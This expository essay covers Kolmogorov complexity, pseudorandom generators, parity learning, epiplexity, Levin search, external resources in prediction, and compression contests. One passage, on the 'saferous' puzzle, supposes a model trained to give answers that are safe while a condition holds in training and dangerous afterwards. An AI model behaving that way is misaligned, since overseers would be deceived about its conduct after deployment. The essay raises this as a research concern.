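Suppose a strong cipher has a 256-bit key and 128-bit blocks. A program that prints the cipher's first million output blocks needs the cipher's code, the key and the number of blocks, perhaps 10,000 bits in all, while the output is 128 million bits long. Three blocks almost certainly determine the key, because the chance that any wrong key reproduces them is about 1 in 2¹²⁸. Solomonoff induction would therefore predict nearly all of the output correctly, with a total error of at most about 10,000 bits. But nobody knows a way to find the key much faster than trying all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. At a billion billion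 keys per second, that would take more than 10⁵¹ years.

A long secret can still be easy to recover. Suppose a linear congruential generator with modulus 2²⁵⁶ visits every value and has a secret multiplier and increment. Together they have about 512 bits, twice as many as the cipher's key, but three outputs are enough to compute them, using the same algebra as for the small generator. The generators that transformers learned to predict were weak compared with a good cipher.

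Cryptographers define a secure pseudorandom generator as a function that stretches a random k-bit seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of k. It may do slightly better than guessing, but its advantage must shrink faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other inverse power of k. In 1982, Andrew Yao proved that a generator meets this definition exactly when no efficient algorithm can predict the next bit of its output from the earlier ones noticeably better than chance.

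Training a network of polynomial size for a polynomial number of steps is an efficient algorithm in this sense, so the definition applies whatever the architecture or training method. The version that Finzi and colleagues use also gives the algorithm polynomially long advice for each k. Pretrained weights are one form of such advice, so the definition also covers training that starts from them.

Secure generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Leonid Levin constructed a single function that is one-way if any function is, so the general assumption can hold even if particular ciphers fail. In December 2026, US officials said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in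 use, though the officials saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

### Finding short programs and breaking codes

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if time-bounded complexity Kᵗ is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that every efficient algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a 1/p(n) fraction of n-bit strings, where p is a fixed polynomial.

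A fast method that computed Kᵗ for every string could distinguish the cipher's output from coin tosses. Given a million coin tosses, it would almost certainly return a value close to a million, but given a million bits from the cipher, it would return about 10,000. No such method can exist if the cipher is a secure generator.

A method that is right for most strings might still fail on every output of the cipher, because the cipher has at most 2²⁵⁶ outputs among 2^1,000,000 strings. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that lengthens its seed by only a few bits and preserves nearly all of the seed's randomness. The generator's outputs are common enough among all strings that a method with very few errors must be right on many of them.

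The proof of the converse uses a function that takes a length ℓ and a string of bits. It runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps and returns ℓ and the program's output. This function is easy to compute. Inverting it means finding an ℓ-bit program that prints a given x. Anyone who could do that quickly could find a shortest program for x by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the inversion succeeded. So if shortest programs are hard to find, this function is hard to invert.

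Approximating Kᵗ is no easier in this sense. Using the string's length as the estimate is nearly right for almost all strings, since most have no short program. Liu and Pass show that if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can do appreciably better than this trivial estimate.

*On One-way Functions from NP-Complete Problems* (Liu and Pass, 2021) studies the conditional problem, which asks whether a fast program shorter than a given length can produce x from a second string y. This problem is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm that always solved it would show that P = NP. For the version without y, it is still unclear whether hardness on a few exceptional strings would be enough to give one-way functions. Liu and Pass revisit this question in *One-Way Functions and Boundary Hardness of Randomized Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*.

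### Parity

A short program may still be easy to find when one method fails to find it. For example, a few lines of code can print the whole numbers in binary one after another (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), and a person can spot the rule. But the standard compression algorithm LZ78 doesn't compress this sequence in the long run, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) points out.

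The parity of an unknown subset of bits is a similar example for gradient training. Each input has d bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in the subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. A program for this function needs one line of code and d bits to specify the subset.

Write sᵢ = 1 if bit i counts and sᵢ = 0 if it doesn't. Every example then gives a linear equation modulo 2. With four input bits, the examples might be:

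| Input | Label | Equation modulo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0100 | 0 | s₂ = 0 |
| 1100 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 0111 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 1 |

The first equation gives s₂ = 0, so s₁ and s₃ are both 1, and the last equation gives s₄ = 0. The label is the parity of bits 1 and 3. Gaussian elimination solves larger problems the same way, in about d³ steps. With d + 10 random examples, the equations have a single solution more than 99.9% of the time.

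Gradient training uses the examples differently. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and let g(x) be how strongly the network's output on input x responds to a small change in one weight. If training minimizes squared error, the only part of that weight's gradient that depends on the hidden subset is

the average of label(x) × g(x) over all inputs x.

This is the correlation between g and the hidden parity. Any two different parities agree on exactly half the inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and g can't correlate strongly with many of them at once. The squares of its correlations with all 2ᵈ parities add up to the average of g². For a randomly chosen subset, the correlation is therefore typically about 2^(−d/2) times the size of g.

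For d = 30, that is about 1/33,000. For d = 100, it is about 10⁻¹⁵, while 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven digits. Almost all of the gradient is the same whichever subset is hidden, so following it gives almost no information about the subset. Averaging over a sample also adds random error, which shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting the signal takes about 2ᵈ examples. For d = 30, that is about a billion, whereas elimination needs about 40.

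Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved a bound of this kind for any differentiable network in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). They also trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d units, wide enough to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did not visibly beat chance.

Their argument depends on the subset being random, so it doesn't explain why a network has trouble with one particular parity, such as the parity of all the bits, which a suitable recurrent network can learn. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that when a network has one hidden layer, gradient descent with small random perturbations fails on any fixed parity that involves enough bits.

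Parities of a few bits are much easier to learn. If exactly three of 100 bits count, there are 161,700 possible subsets, and the typical correlation is about 1/400, which training can detect. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) found that ordinary stochastic training learns parities near the computational limit, so networks can learn some parities.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that parity can be hard to learn even without bad local minima, where training gets stuck because every small change increases the loss. The paper studies tree tensor networks, in which each node of a tree combines its inputs by multiplying and adding them. These networks can represent parity, and every local minimum with the smallest possible weights for its function is a global minimum. The difficulty can come instead from saddle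 points, where the loss is almost flat but still has a way down. Near a half-learned parity of n bits, the loss falls no faster than the distance moved raised to the power n/2. With 40 bits, a move of 0.1 lowers the loss by something like 10⁻²⁰. Ordinary networks can also have bad local minima, and this result doesn't rule them out as a cause of difficulty there.

### Networks built to run another algorithm

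Gradient training can learn parity if someone designs the starting weights for it. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved a much more general result in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. If some efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, then a polynomial-size network with specially chosen starting weights can learn the same class almost as accurately, in a polynomial number of training steps that each use one example. The starting weights don't depend on which function in the class the network has to learn.

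In the proof, the network is designed to emulate the other algorithm, which for parity can be Gaussian elimination. The gradient updates write information from each example into weights that serve as memory, and the rest of the network carries out the algorithm's next step. Abbe and Sandon can use a single starting network for everything learnable within a fixed polynomial limit on time and examples, by having it emulate an algorithm that covers all those cases.

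Updating on one example at a time matters because averaging over many examples hides their details. Abbe and Sandon prove that if each step uses the exact average gradient plus noise, even specially chosen starting weights don't help with random parities. For sufficiently many input bits n, a network of polynomial size stays within 2^(−n/10) of chance for up to 2^(n/10) steps. The noise can be exponentially small. Rounding would remove noise that small from the labels, and elimination would still work.

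Flipped labels do much more damage. Elimination adds equations together, and if a tenth of the labels are wrong, the sum of twenty equations is right only 50.6% of the time. Abbe and Sandon note that learning parities from noisy labels can be hard for every algorithm. So a short program that is easy to find from clean data can become infeasible to find when a small fraction of the labels are flipped.

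What gradient descent can learn depends on its precision relative to the number of examples averaged, not on batch size alone. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) proves that with enough precision, gradient descent on batches, or on all the data at once, can also simulate any algorithm that learns from examples. If the precision is too coarse, batch training can do no more than methods that use only statistical averages, which can't learn parities efficiently.

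The positive result doesn't show that an ordinary network would discover Gaussian elimination, because people have already put the learning algorithm into the starting weights, and training mostly supplies it with data. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to run a learning algorithm this way. They also show that noisy full-gradient training from ordinary random starting weights fails on a typical parity, because random weights don't favour one subset over another of the same size. Shaw and colleagues' networks illustrate that gradient training may not find a short program even when the network can hold it and the loss rewards it.

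The universality result also doesn't extend to the cipher. It applies only to functions that some efficient algorithm can learn, and no efficient algorithm can learn a secure generator.

### Epiplexity

The cipher's output and the small generator's output both have low Kolmogorov complexity because both have short programs, but they look very different to an observer with limited computing time. Finzi and colleagues introduce epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", to measure how much structure such an observer can extract.

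Let X be random data, and consider programs P that assign probabilities to possible data within a time limit T. Choose the one that minimizes

|P| + the average of log₂(1/P(X)).

This is the MDL rule with a time limit. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of X, and the second term is its time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. For four million bits of data, the approximate values are:

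| Data | K | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 | a small constant |
| Small generator | at most 400 | 0 | at most 400 |
| Secure cipher with a random key | at most 10,000 | 4,000,000 | a small constant |

For the cipher, a polynomial-time observer does best with the short program that treats all strings as equally likely. Knowing the cipher's code doesn't help without the key. Finzi and colleagues prove that the n-bit output of any secure generator has time-bounded entropy greater than n − 2 − nε and epiplexity of at most a constant plus nε, where ε is the negligible advantage in the definition of security. Pseudorandom data therefore count almost entirely as noise, even though their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny.

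This result depends on averaging over random keys. If X is the output for one fixed key, the best program can include that key. The same definition then gives an epiplexity of up to 10,000 bits and an entropy of zero, although the key is no easier for a learner to find. The definition limits the chosen program's running time, but not the time needed to find that program. Finzi and colleagues mention that one could instead allow only models that a particular training method can reach.

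An observer with limited time may also need a longer program than the one that generated the data. In Conway's Game of Life, a few fixed rules determine which cells of a grid live or die at each step. An observer without enough time to run those rules can still learn about the shapes that emerge, such as gliders that move across the grid, and how they interact. A network trained on such data may do best with a description that the original program doesn't contain.

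For real data, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the area between the training loss curve and the final loss, or from a stricter code based on training a student network on data generated by a teacher. The two estimates generally rank datasets similarly. The theory is less developed for highly structured data. Assuming one-way functions exist, they prove that some data has epiplexity that grows at least like the logarithm of its length, but this lower bound is far less than what large networks seem to learn.

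### Levin search

If a short, fast program exists, one can also search for it directly. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a way to divide computing time among all programs without knowing which of them halt. The search proceeds in phases, and in phase i it runs each program p for

2ⁱ × 2^(−|p|) steps.

Each phase of Levin search doubles the time given to every program, and each additional bit of length halves it. If a program of ℓ bits solves the problem in t steps, the search finds it after at most about 4 × 2^ℓ × t steps. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps takes at most about four billion steps to find, which is practical. A 400-bit program remains infeasible to find because of the factor 2⁴⁰⁰. Levin search also doesn't necessarily find the shortest program, since a slightly longer one may run much faster and be found first.

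In 1997, Jürgen Schmidhuber used this approach to find a network's weights. He did so by searching for a short program that prints them, not by adjusting the weights. Piepenbrock's *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity* explains and reproduces the experiment. The network has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and its single output is a weighted sum of them. In one task, it has to count the ones, so every weight should be 1.

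Three training examples give only three equations, which can't determine 100 weights. Gradient training also never changes a weight whose input is 0 in all three examples. Levin search can still find the right weights because a short program prints them.

The programs use thirteen numbered instructions. One solution is the program 1, 0, 2, 0. Instruction 1 outputs the contents of a memory address, here address 0, and instruction 2 jumps to an address, again 0. Address 0 holds the first number of the program, which is 1. The program therefore outputs 1 repeatedly until it has filled in all 100 weights, which takes 201 steps. Piepenbrock searched programs of up to four numbers, made 74 runs and found two solutions, both of which counted correctly on the test examples.

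Schmidhuber's second task was to add up the positions of the inputs that are 1. The correct weights are the positions themselves, which a short program can also print. The reproduction found the same solutions as the original for both tasks. But these tasks were easy for program search because their weights follow very simple patterns. Even for small programs, Piepenbrock had to limit the working memory to 10 cells, because allowing 1,000, as Schmidhuber did, would have hugely increased the number of candidate programs.

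Levin search, evolutionary methods and several other search algorithms use only a candidate's score, which measures how much of the data it reproduces. *The program is still there* shows that for such searches, the bits of structure supplied in advance plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of trials still needed must be at least a fixed fraction of K. If that fraction were one half, finding a 400-bit program with no structure supplied would take at least 2²⁰⁰ trials. Supplying 150 bits of structure could reduce this to 2⁵⁰.

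The algebra that solves the small generator works out the multiplier directly from the outputs. It is not a search of this kind, because it never scores a candidate rule. Gaussian elimination solves parity in the same way.

### Asking a language model for the program

A language model can also take the data as input and generate a candidate program. In the KoLMogorov Test (Yoran et al., ICLR 2025), a model receives a sequence and tries to write the shortest program that prints it. The natural sequences are pieces of audio, Wikipedia text and human DNA, mostly 128 bytes long. The synthetic sequences come from random programs in a small language with operations such as counting, repeating, filtering and interleaving.

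The table gives the share of programs that printed the right sequence. The numbers in brackets are the average length of the correct programs relative to the gzip file, so a value above 1 means the gzip file was shorter.

| Model | Text | DNA | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6.5% (3.17) | 24.8% (2.06) | 33.3% (2.18) |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% (1.94) | 50.3% (1.73) | 44.7% (1.65) |
| SeqCoder-8B | 0% | 0% | 92.5% (0.56) |

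Llama and GPT-4o were general-purpose models that wrote Python. On average, their correct programs were longer than the gzip files, and some errors came from elaborate programs that tried to repeat the input. A program that contains the whole sequence counts as correct, so accuracy alone doesn't show that a model found a pattern. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before answering, did about as well as GPT-4o.

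Yoran and colleagues trained SeqCoder on a million synthetic programs paired with their outputs. It found short programs for new sequences of the same kind, but almost none for natural data. This is partly a failure to generalize, but a 128-byte sample of natural data may also have no program much shorter than itself.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and there don't appear to be published results for newer models. Models have improved greatly on other tests of finding rules. On ARC-AGI-2, where models must work out the rule behind a few coloured grids, ARC Prize's *Results* list a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Current models would probably do much better on the synthetic sequences, but even they couldn't compress the output of a secure cipher without its key.

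## When the program relies on an operating system and hardware

The fifty-character Python program that prints the small generator's values needs the Python interpreter, which takes up tens of megabytes with its libraries, and an operating system and a processor to run the interpreter. Other programs rely on far more outside information. One command of 28 characters, or 224 bits, prints the whole of *Hamlet*, about 1.5 million bits of text, by downloading it from a website. Nearly all the information in the output comes from the website, so the command isn't a compressed copy of the play.

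### Counting what a program borrows

Write r for an external resource, which is anything a program uses that is not in its own code, and treat r as a string of bits. A self-contained program for x can first generate r and then run the shortest program that produces x from r. Therefore

K(x) ≤ K(r) + K(x|r) + a small overhead,

where the overhead covers the code that joins the two parts and marks where the first one ends.

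If r is the file that contains the play, K(x|r) is tiny, but K(r) is about as large as K(x), so the download has only moved the information from the program to the file. If r is a copy of the whole web, the inequality still holds, but K(r) is so large that the bound is useless. The bound is tightest when r contains only what the program uses.

The resource r shortens the program by K(x) − K(x|r) bits. By the inequality, this can't be much more than K(r), so a resource with a short description saves only a few bits even if it contains x. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* gives the example of a program that prints all possible books, which is much shorter than one that prints only *Romeo and Juliet*. The play appears in the first program's output, but specifying where takes about as many bits as the play itself.

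A neural network that imitates a program may need to hold some of r in its weights. How much depends on whether r is a fixed file, the behaviour of a processor, or an input that arrives while the program runs.

### Libraries and files

A library or data file that never changes is effectively part of the program. Programmers often copy the library routines a program needs into the program's own file, which makes the file longer but doesn't change the output. A network's weights can also store such material. Suppose a script runs the small generator but prints each value as an English word, which it looks up in a file of number names, so the output begins "seven, six, one, eight". The script contains the file's name but not the words, while a network that reproduces the output has to store all sixteen words, which take about 750 bits as a plain list. If the file also lists the names of the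 next thousand numbers, the network doesn't need them and couldn't learn them from the output.

If a script's output depends on every part of a file of a million incompressible bytes, then by the counting argument the network's weights need about eight million bits to hold that file. A very short script can therefore compute a function that only a large network can represent.

A joint description of several functions that use the same library needs to include the library only once. Suppose a hundred 400-bit scripts all use the same million-bit library. Describing all hundred functions together takes about 1,040,000 bits, while describing them separately, each with its own copy of the library, takes about 100 million bits in total.

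### The processor

On a machine that stores whole numbers in four bits, the small generator doesn't need the instruction "mod 16". The machine computes 5 × current + 3 and keeps only the lowest four bits, which is the same as taking the remainder. On a machine with eight-bit numbers, the same line of code turns 7 into 38, then 193, 200 and 235. Programmers often choose a modulus of 2³² so that a 32-bit processor takes the remainder automatically.

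We can choose a reference machine that has four-bit numbers, in which case taking the remainder adds nothing to the program's length. Otherwise, the program has to include instructions that simulate four-bit numbers, which here means writing "mod 16". Simulating a whole processor takes a longer program. A 100,000-byte emulator, for instance, adds 800,000 bits. The emulator is the same for every program written for that processor, so it serves as the interpreter in the invariance theorem.

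Rounding is harder to imitate. Most processors store fractions with 53 binary digits of precision, so 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. Usually such errors don't matter, but some programs amplify them. The rule

next = 4 × current × (1 − current),

applied to numbers between 0 and 1, doubles a small error at each step on average. An error in the 53rd binary digit takes roughly fifty steps to become as large as the numbers themselves. Two processors that round differently will then print unrelated sequences from the same code and the same start value.

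To reproduce such a sequence, a network must reproduce the rounding exactly. The rounding rule is short, so it adds little to the length of the weights. But if the network's arithmetic uses 8 or 16 bits, it has to do each 53-bit multiplication piece by piece, and the extra steps may require more layers or more repetitions.

Some hardware behaviour changes from run to run. A parallel processor may add numbers in whatever order the partial results arrive, and the order affects the last digits of the sum. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A complete description of the processor doesn't determine the order in a particular run, so the order counts as another live input.

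### Live inputs

Clocks, random sources, network connections and users all supply information while a program runs. Write u for everything they supply during one run. The code, the fixed resources and u together determine the output x, so

K(x) ≤ |code| + K(r) + K(u) + a small overhead.

Unlike r, u can be new each time. Training on the outputs of earlier runs can teach a network the code and the parts of r that the program used, but not the next u, unless the inputs have a pattern of their own. For example, if users nearly always type "yes" after a certain question, a network can learn that. Such a pattern comes from the users, so nobody could find it by reading the program.

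If a physical random source supplies n fair, independent bits and the program prints them, every predictor has an average log loss of at least n bits over the whole output. More data, more weights or a better training method can't lower that minimum. But a network that receives the same bits as input only has to learn the function from inputs to outputs, which in this case just copies the input.

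### Starting the small generator from a clock

Suppose the small generator takes its start value from a clock:

start = seconds mod 16.

The program then follows the usual rule for 100 values and stops. If people start it at irregular times, all sixteen start values are equally likely. The first value of each run takes 4 bits to encode, and the other 99 follow from the rule. A plain list of the values from 1,000 runs takes 400,000 bits. A program that contains the rule and the 1,000 start values needs about 400 + 4,000 = 4,400 bits.

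A network can learn the rule from these runs as easily as before, since every run contains examples of it. The best it can do for the first value of a new run is to give each possibility a probability of 1/16. A large network might memorise the start values of the training runs and get its training loss below 4 bits per run, but its loss on new runs would still average at least 4 bits.

The 4 bits can arrive over several outputs. Suppose the program prints 0 for values below 8 and 1 for the rest. Starting from 7, one cycle of outputs is 0001110111100010. Four outputs don't always identify the position in the cycle, because 0111 occurs twice, but five always do. For a learner that has the rule, the total log loss is 4 bits, spread over the first five outputs, with no errors after that.

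The loss can also be less than 4 bits per run. If a scheduler starts the program every ten seconds, the start values are 0, 10, 4, 14, 8, 2, 12 and 6, repeating in that order. A learner that sees the runs in order can predict each start value, although the pattern comes from the scheduler and not the generator. A learner that receives the clock reading with each run doesn't have to guess the start value at all.

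A learner can recover the rule because the program reads the clock only once per run. If the program instead added four fresh random bits to every value before taking the remainder, each output would be equally likely to be any of the sixteen values, regardless of the earlier outputs. The outputs alone would then contain no information about the multiplier 5. A learner that also saw the random bits could subtract them and find the rule.

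Clocks are often poor sources of secrecy. A clock that counts nanoseconds may give a 64-bit reading, but anyone who knows to the nearest second when a run started has only a billion readings to try, or about 30 bits. Even a strong cipher is easy to break if its key is computed from such a reading.

### The information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues developed a general theory of prediction with external resources. They use the term "information vantage point" for all the information a learner has access to. The same information can be close at hand for one learner and out of reach for another, and they measure this by the length of the shortest pointer to it. They list four pointers to the text of *Hamlet*, from longest to shortest:

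| Pointer | What the reader needs |
|---|---|
| The full text | Nothing further |
| The text as a gzip file | A program that unpacks gzip files |
| A 28-character download command | A command shell and an internet connection |
| The words "Text of Hamlet" | The play in memory, or knowledge of where to find it |

Each pointer is shorter than the one before because the reader's surroundings hold more of the information.

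Formally, the vantage point is a universal machine U with an oracle q, an infinite string that programs can read but that doesn't count toward their length. If q is a copy of the web and the learner's disks, a short program can find a Python interpreter, libraries and a dataset in q and combine them into an advanced predictor. A program that contains next year's sports results can't be short, because q doesn't contain them.

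The ideal learner is Solomonoff induction with this oracle. Let M(x|q) be the probability that U, given q and a program whose bits are coin tosses, prints output that begins with x. The learner's log loss on x is −log₂ M(x|q). This is the same weighted vote of programs as before, except that programs can now use q without containing it, which can make them shorter.

Now take any rival predictor with program p. The information that p has about x, beyond what is in q, is the amount by which access to p would reduce the ideal learner's loss:

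I(p : x | q) = −log₂ M(x|q) + log₂ M(x|p, q).

The main theorem bounds the rival's advantage:

ideal learner's loss − rival's loss ≤ I(p : x | q) + c,

where c depends only on U. To see why, consider an ideal learner that can read both p and q. It can run the rival, so its loss is at most the rival's loss plus a constant. The learner with q alone does worse than this one by exactly I(p : x | q), so it can't do worse than the rival by more than that amount plus the constant.

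In the clock example, the ideal learner loses about 4,000 bits on the start values of the next 1,000 runs. By the theorem, another learner that loses only 100 bits must contain about 3,900 bits of information about those start values, perhaps as a list. A better algorithm can't reduce the loss that far without this information.

Earlier bounds used the length of the rival's program, which can be misleading. A program that includes a million coin tosses is very long, but tosses unrelated to x give the rival no advantage. Measuring the program's information about x, instead of its length, leaves them out.

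A second theorem limits how anyone could obtain a better rival. Suppose a piece of new code, r bits long, uses q and some random bits to write the program p. On average, p then has at most r + c more bits of information about x than q has, where c is a constant. The chance of exceeding this limit by k bits is at most 1 in 2ᵏ. For example, guessing all 1,000 start values at random succeeds with probability 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰⁰.

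Ebtekar and colleagues conclude from this that no realistic predictor does much better than the ideal one. Their conclusion depends on the mathematics and on the assumption that every physical process is computable. An engineer designing a predictor is a physical process, so under this assumption the engineer's work amounts to running a program on the information available, and the second theorem applies.

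### What the oracle leaves out

The oracle is a fixed snapshot. Ebtekar and colleagues also describe it as a layer that fetches data on demand, but they treat the two descriptions as equivalent because the data never change and the theory ignores the time fetching takes. Libraries, files and processor manuals fit into such a snapshot. A clock's future readings don't, so they must be part of x, the data the learner tries to predict. For live inputs, the theory guarantees only that nobody with the same vantage point can predict much better than the learner.

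The predictions also depend on whether past data go into the oracle or into the sequence being predicted. Suppose the past data are a very long run of zeros. If the zeros are the beginning of the sequence, the probability that the next symbol is 1 falls towards zero as the run grows. If they are in the oracle and the learner starts afresh, the probability of a 1 never drops below a fixed positive level, because the learner is compared with other predictors on the new data alone, and "always predict 1" is a simple predictor. Starting afresh gives a separate guarantee for each new stretch of data, but the bound on the total loss then grows with the number of stretches.

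The theory ignores computing time. If q contains the code of a strong cipher but not its key, the ideal learner works out the key from three blocks of output, which no real computer could do. Ebtekar and colleagues say that much of today's software could in principle be derived from what people knew in 1960, and that with unlimited computation perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer. A learner in 1960 couldn't derive new observations, such as the data from later telescopes, or unpredictable developments in art, culture and politics.

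This makes the theory a poor measure of software's practical value. Like K, it would assign almost no value to AlphaZero's trained weights if the oracle already held the training code and the rules of the game. Ebtekar and colleagues leave time-limited versions of the theory to future work.

The main theorem also applies only to log loss, which lets an uncertain learner hedge. If the score is the number of wrong guesses, there is a sequence on which the ideal learner's best guess is wrong at every bit. On that sequence, one of the two simplest competing predictors, "always 0" and "always 1", is right at least half the time. Constructing the sequence requires the ideal learner's uncomputable probabilities, so Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that it would arise naturally.

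### The dispute over the choice of language

Putting everything a learner knows into an oracle is partly a response to the old objection that program length depends on the reference machine, so a suitable machine can make any finite data look simple. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) considers a sequence that begins with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter. A learner using Python will therefore expect another zero, while a learner using the gruesome machine will expect a one. Nothing in the definition of Solomonoff induction favours either machine.

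The name comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, but if the next one is grue, it will be blue. Ebtekar and colleagues adapt the puzzle to AI training by calling an answer "saferous" if it is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training and fails afterwards, training a model to give safe answers also trains it to give saferous ones.

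The invariance theorem doesn't remove the dependence on the choice of machine, because its constant depends on which two machines are compared. Sterkenburg points out that for any one sequence, the difference in complexity "can be literally anything", depending on the machines chosen. Sterkenburg also observes that any computable predictor counts as a finite approximation to Solomonoff induction on some machine. The advice to approximate Solomonoff induction therefore doesn't rule out any method unless someone also argues for a particular machine.

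Defenders such as Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, reply that the differences disappear as data accumulate, so the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. Each ideal learner gives some weight to the other's predictions, so if a computable process generates the data, the two will almost surely come to agree. Neth accepts this but argues that defenders can't have both guaranteed agreement and a usable method. The ideal learners are uncomputable, so in practice people can use only approximations, and two computable approximations don't always converge. Each leaves out some programs, and a program that only one of them includes can keep their predictions from converging.

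In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), Herrmann attacks another argument for simplicity, which relies on theorems showing that a short hypothesis that fits many examples will probably predict well. Herrmann proves a very similar theorem that could be used in the same way to argue for complex hypotheses. The counting in these proofs works for any list of candidates that someone fixes before seeing the data. A list of 2¹⁰⁰ bizarre functions gets the same guarantee as a list of the 2¹⁰⁰ simplest ones, so the theorem gives no reason to choose one list over the other. "Prefer complexity" still can't serve as a general rule, because no such list can cover more than a tiny share of all complex functions.

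Rathmanner and Hutter suggested reducing the problem by putting prior knowledge in front of the data. A learner that has already read all of science is predicting how a very long sequence continues, even if the new data are just ten zeros. Ebtekar and colleagues go further and put every available language into the oracle. A combined machine can hold interpreters for three machines that people consider reasonable, and choosing one takes at most three bits plus a constant. A machine designed to make particular data look simple is available only if someone had it before the data arrived. Anyone who builds it afterwards must put information about the data into its design, and the main theorem accounts for that information.

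I think this is a good answer to machines rigged after the fact, but it doesn't answer Neth's question. It shows that a learner will do nearly as well as any method it could have used, not that an ordinary language predicts better than a gruesome one. A civilisation whose entire library described the world in gruesome terms would make gruesome predictions, and the theorem would still hold for it. Ebtekar and colleagues say they can't be sure the ideal learner will predict accurately.

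The answer also depends on the size of the constants. Bauwens and colleagues quote Kolmogorov's doubt that anyone could choose a reference machine non-arbitrarily. Kolmogorov expected complexities on reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, which is small compared with the complexity of *War and Peace* but large compared with that of a string of ten zeros. Even in theory, the last bit of K depends on the choice of machine. Bauwens and colleagues note that on some universal machines every string has an even complexity, and on others every string has an odd one.

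The size of a Python installation is only an upper bound on how much longer a program needs to be on a bare processor than in Python. Python and its libraries take up hundreds of millions of bits, far more than Kolmogorov's estimate of the difference between platforms, but the script for the small generator uses only a loop, some arithmetic and a print statement. A programmer could write the same thing for a bare processor in a few hundred bytes or so, most of them for displaying the numbers.

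### How contests settle the accounting

A contest for short programs must specify the reference machine. The Hutter Prize rewards programs that losslessly compress enwik9, a one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia. An entrant submits a compressor, which must produce a file that recreates enwik9 when run. The score is the size of the compressor plus the size of that file. The programs may not read other files or dictionaries or use a network, but they may use standard libraries for tasks such as reading and writing files. The length of any command-line options they need also counts.

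The file that recreates enwik9 has to include the decompressor. Otherwise, as the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* points out, a one-gigabyte "decompressor" that contains all of enwik9 could print it from an archive of zero bytes. In terms of the inequality, this would move everything into r and leave r out of the score. The organisers also refuse to supply a database of background knowledge that entrants could use without counting its size, arguing that a short, clever program should be able to extract one from the Wikipedia text itself.

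Trained weights count towards an entry's size like any other data, so an entry that includes many millions of them can't compete. An entrant can instead submit the untrained network and its training code, and let the network learn from the text while decompressing it. Blier and Ollivier used this successive code for image labels. According to the organisers, large transformers have achieved the best compression of enwik9 this way, but they are too slow for the prize.

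Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, the Hutter Prize limits computing time. Programs have about 50 hours on the test machines, with ten gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor. The organisers say that without limits, a program of a few kilobytes could simulate the universe, find enwik9, the file to be compressed, in the simulation and print it, if the universe follows computable laws from a simple starting state. Real entries are much larger. The prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists 109,685,197 bytes as the total to beat, about a ninth of the original file.

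The size of an entry doesn't include the operating system or the processor. The organisers say that a single platform, such as a universal Turing machine, would be ideal, but that Windows and Linux programs cover most needs in practice. It isn't always clear what counts toward the size. The rules also accept Python source code, and in *Question about Python option*, Harly H. (2023) asked whether a single Python file is enough for an entry and how the organisers would calculate its size.

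Mahoney's *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark*, written for a related contest, requires the hardware, operating system, compiler and programming language to be general-purpose, publicly available and not designed to improve the ranking. Entrants must include any library that isn't normally part of Windows. The name of the compressed file may not affect the result, because an entrant could hide data in it. These rules put the accessibility argument into practice by limiting entrants to machines that already exist, so that nobody can build a new one that has the answer built in.

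Size-limited demos follow more generous rules. A 4K intro is a program of at most 4,096 bytes, or 32,768 bits, that generates moving pictures and usually music. *Four Kilobyte Art* (Reunanen, 2014) describes *Elevated*, a 2009 intro in which a camera moves over a snowy landscape with lakes, clouds and mist. Programmers generate such scenes with formulas because 4,096 bytes leave practically no room for stored images or sound.

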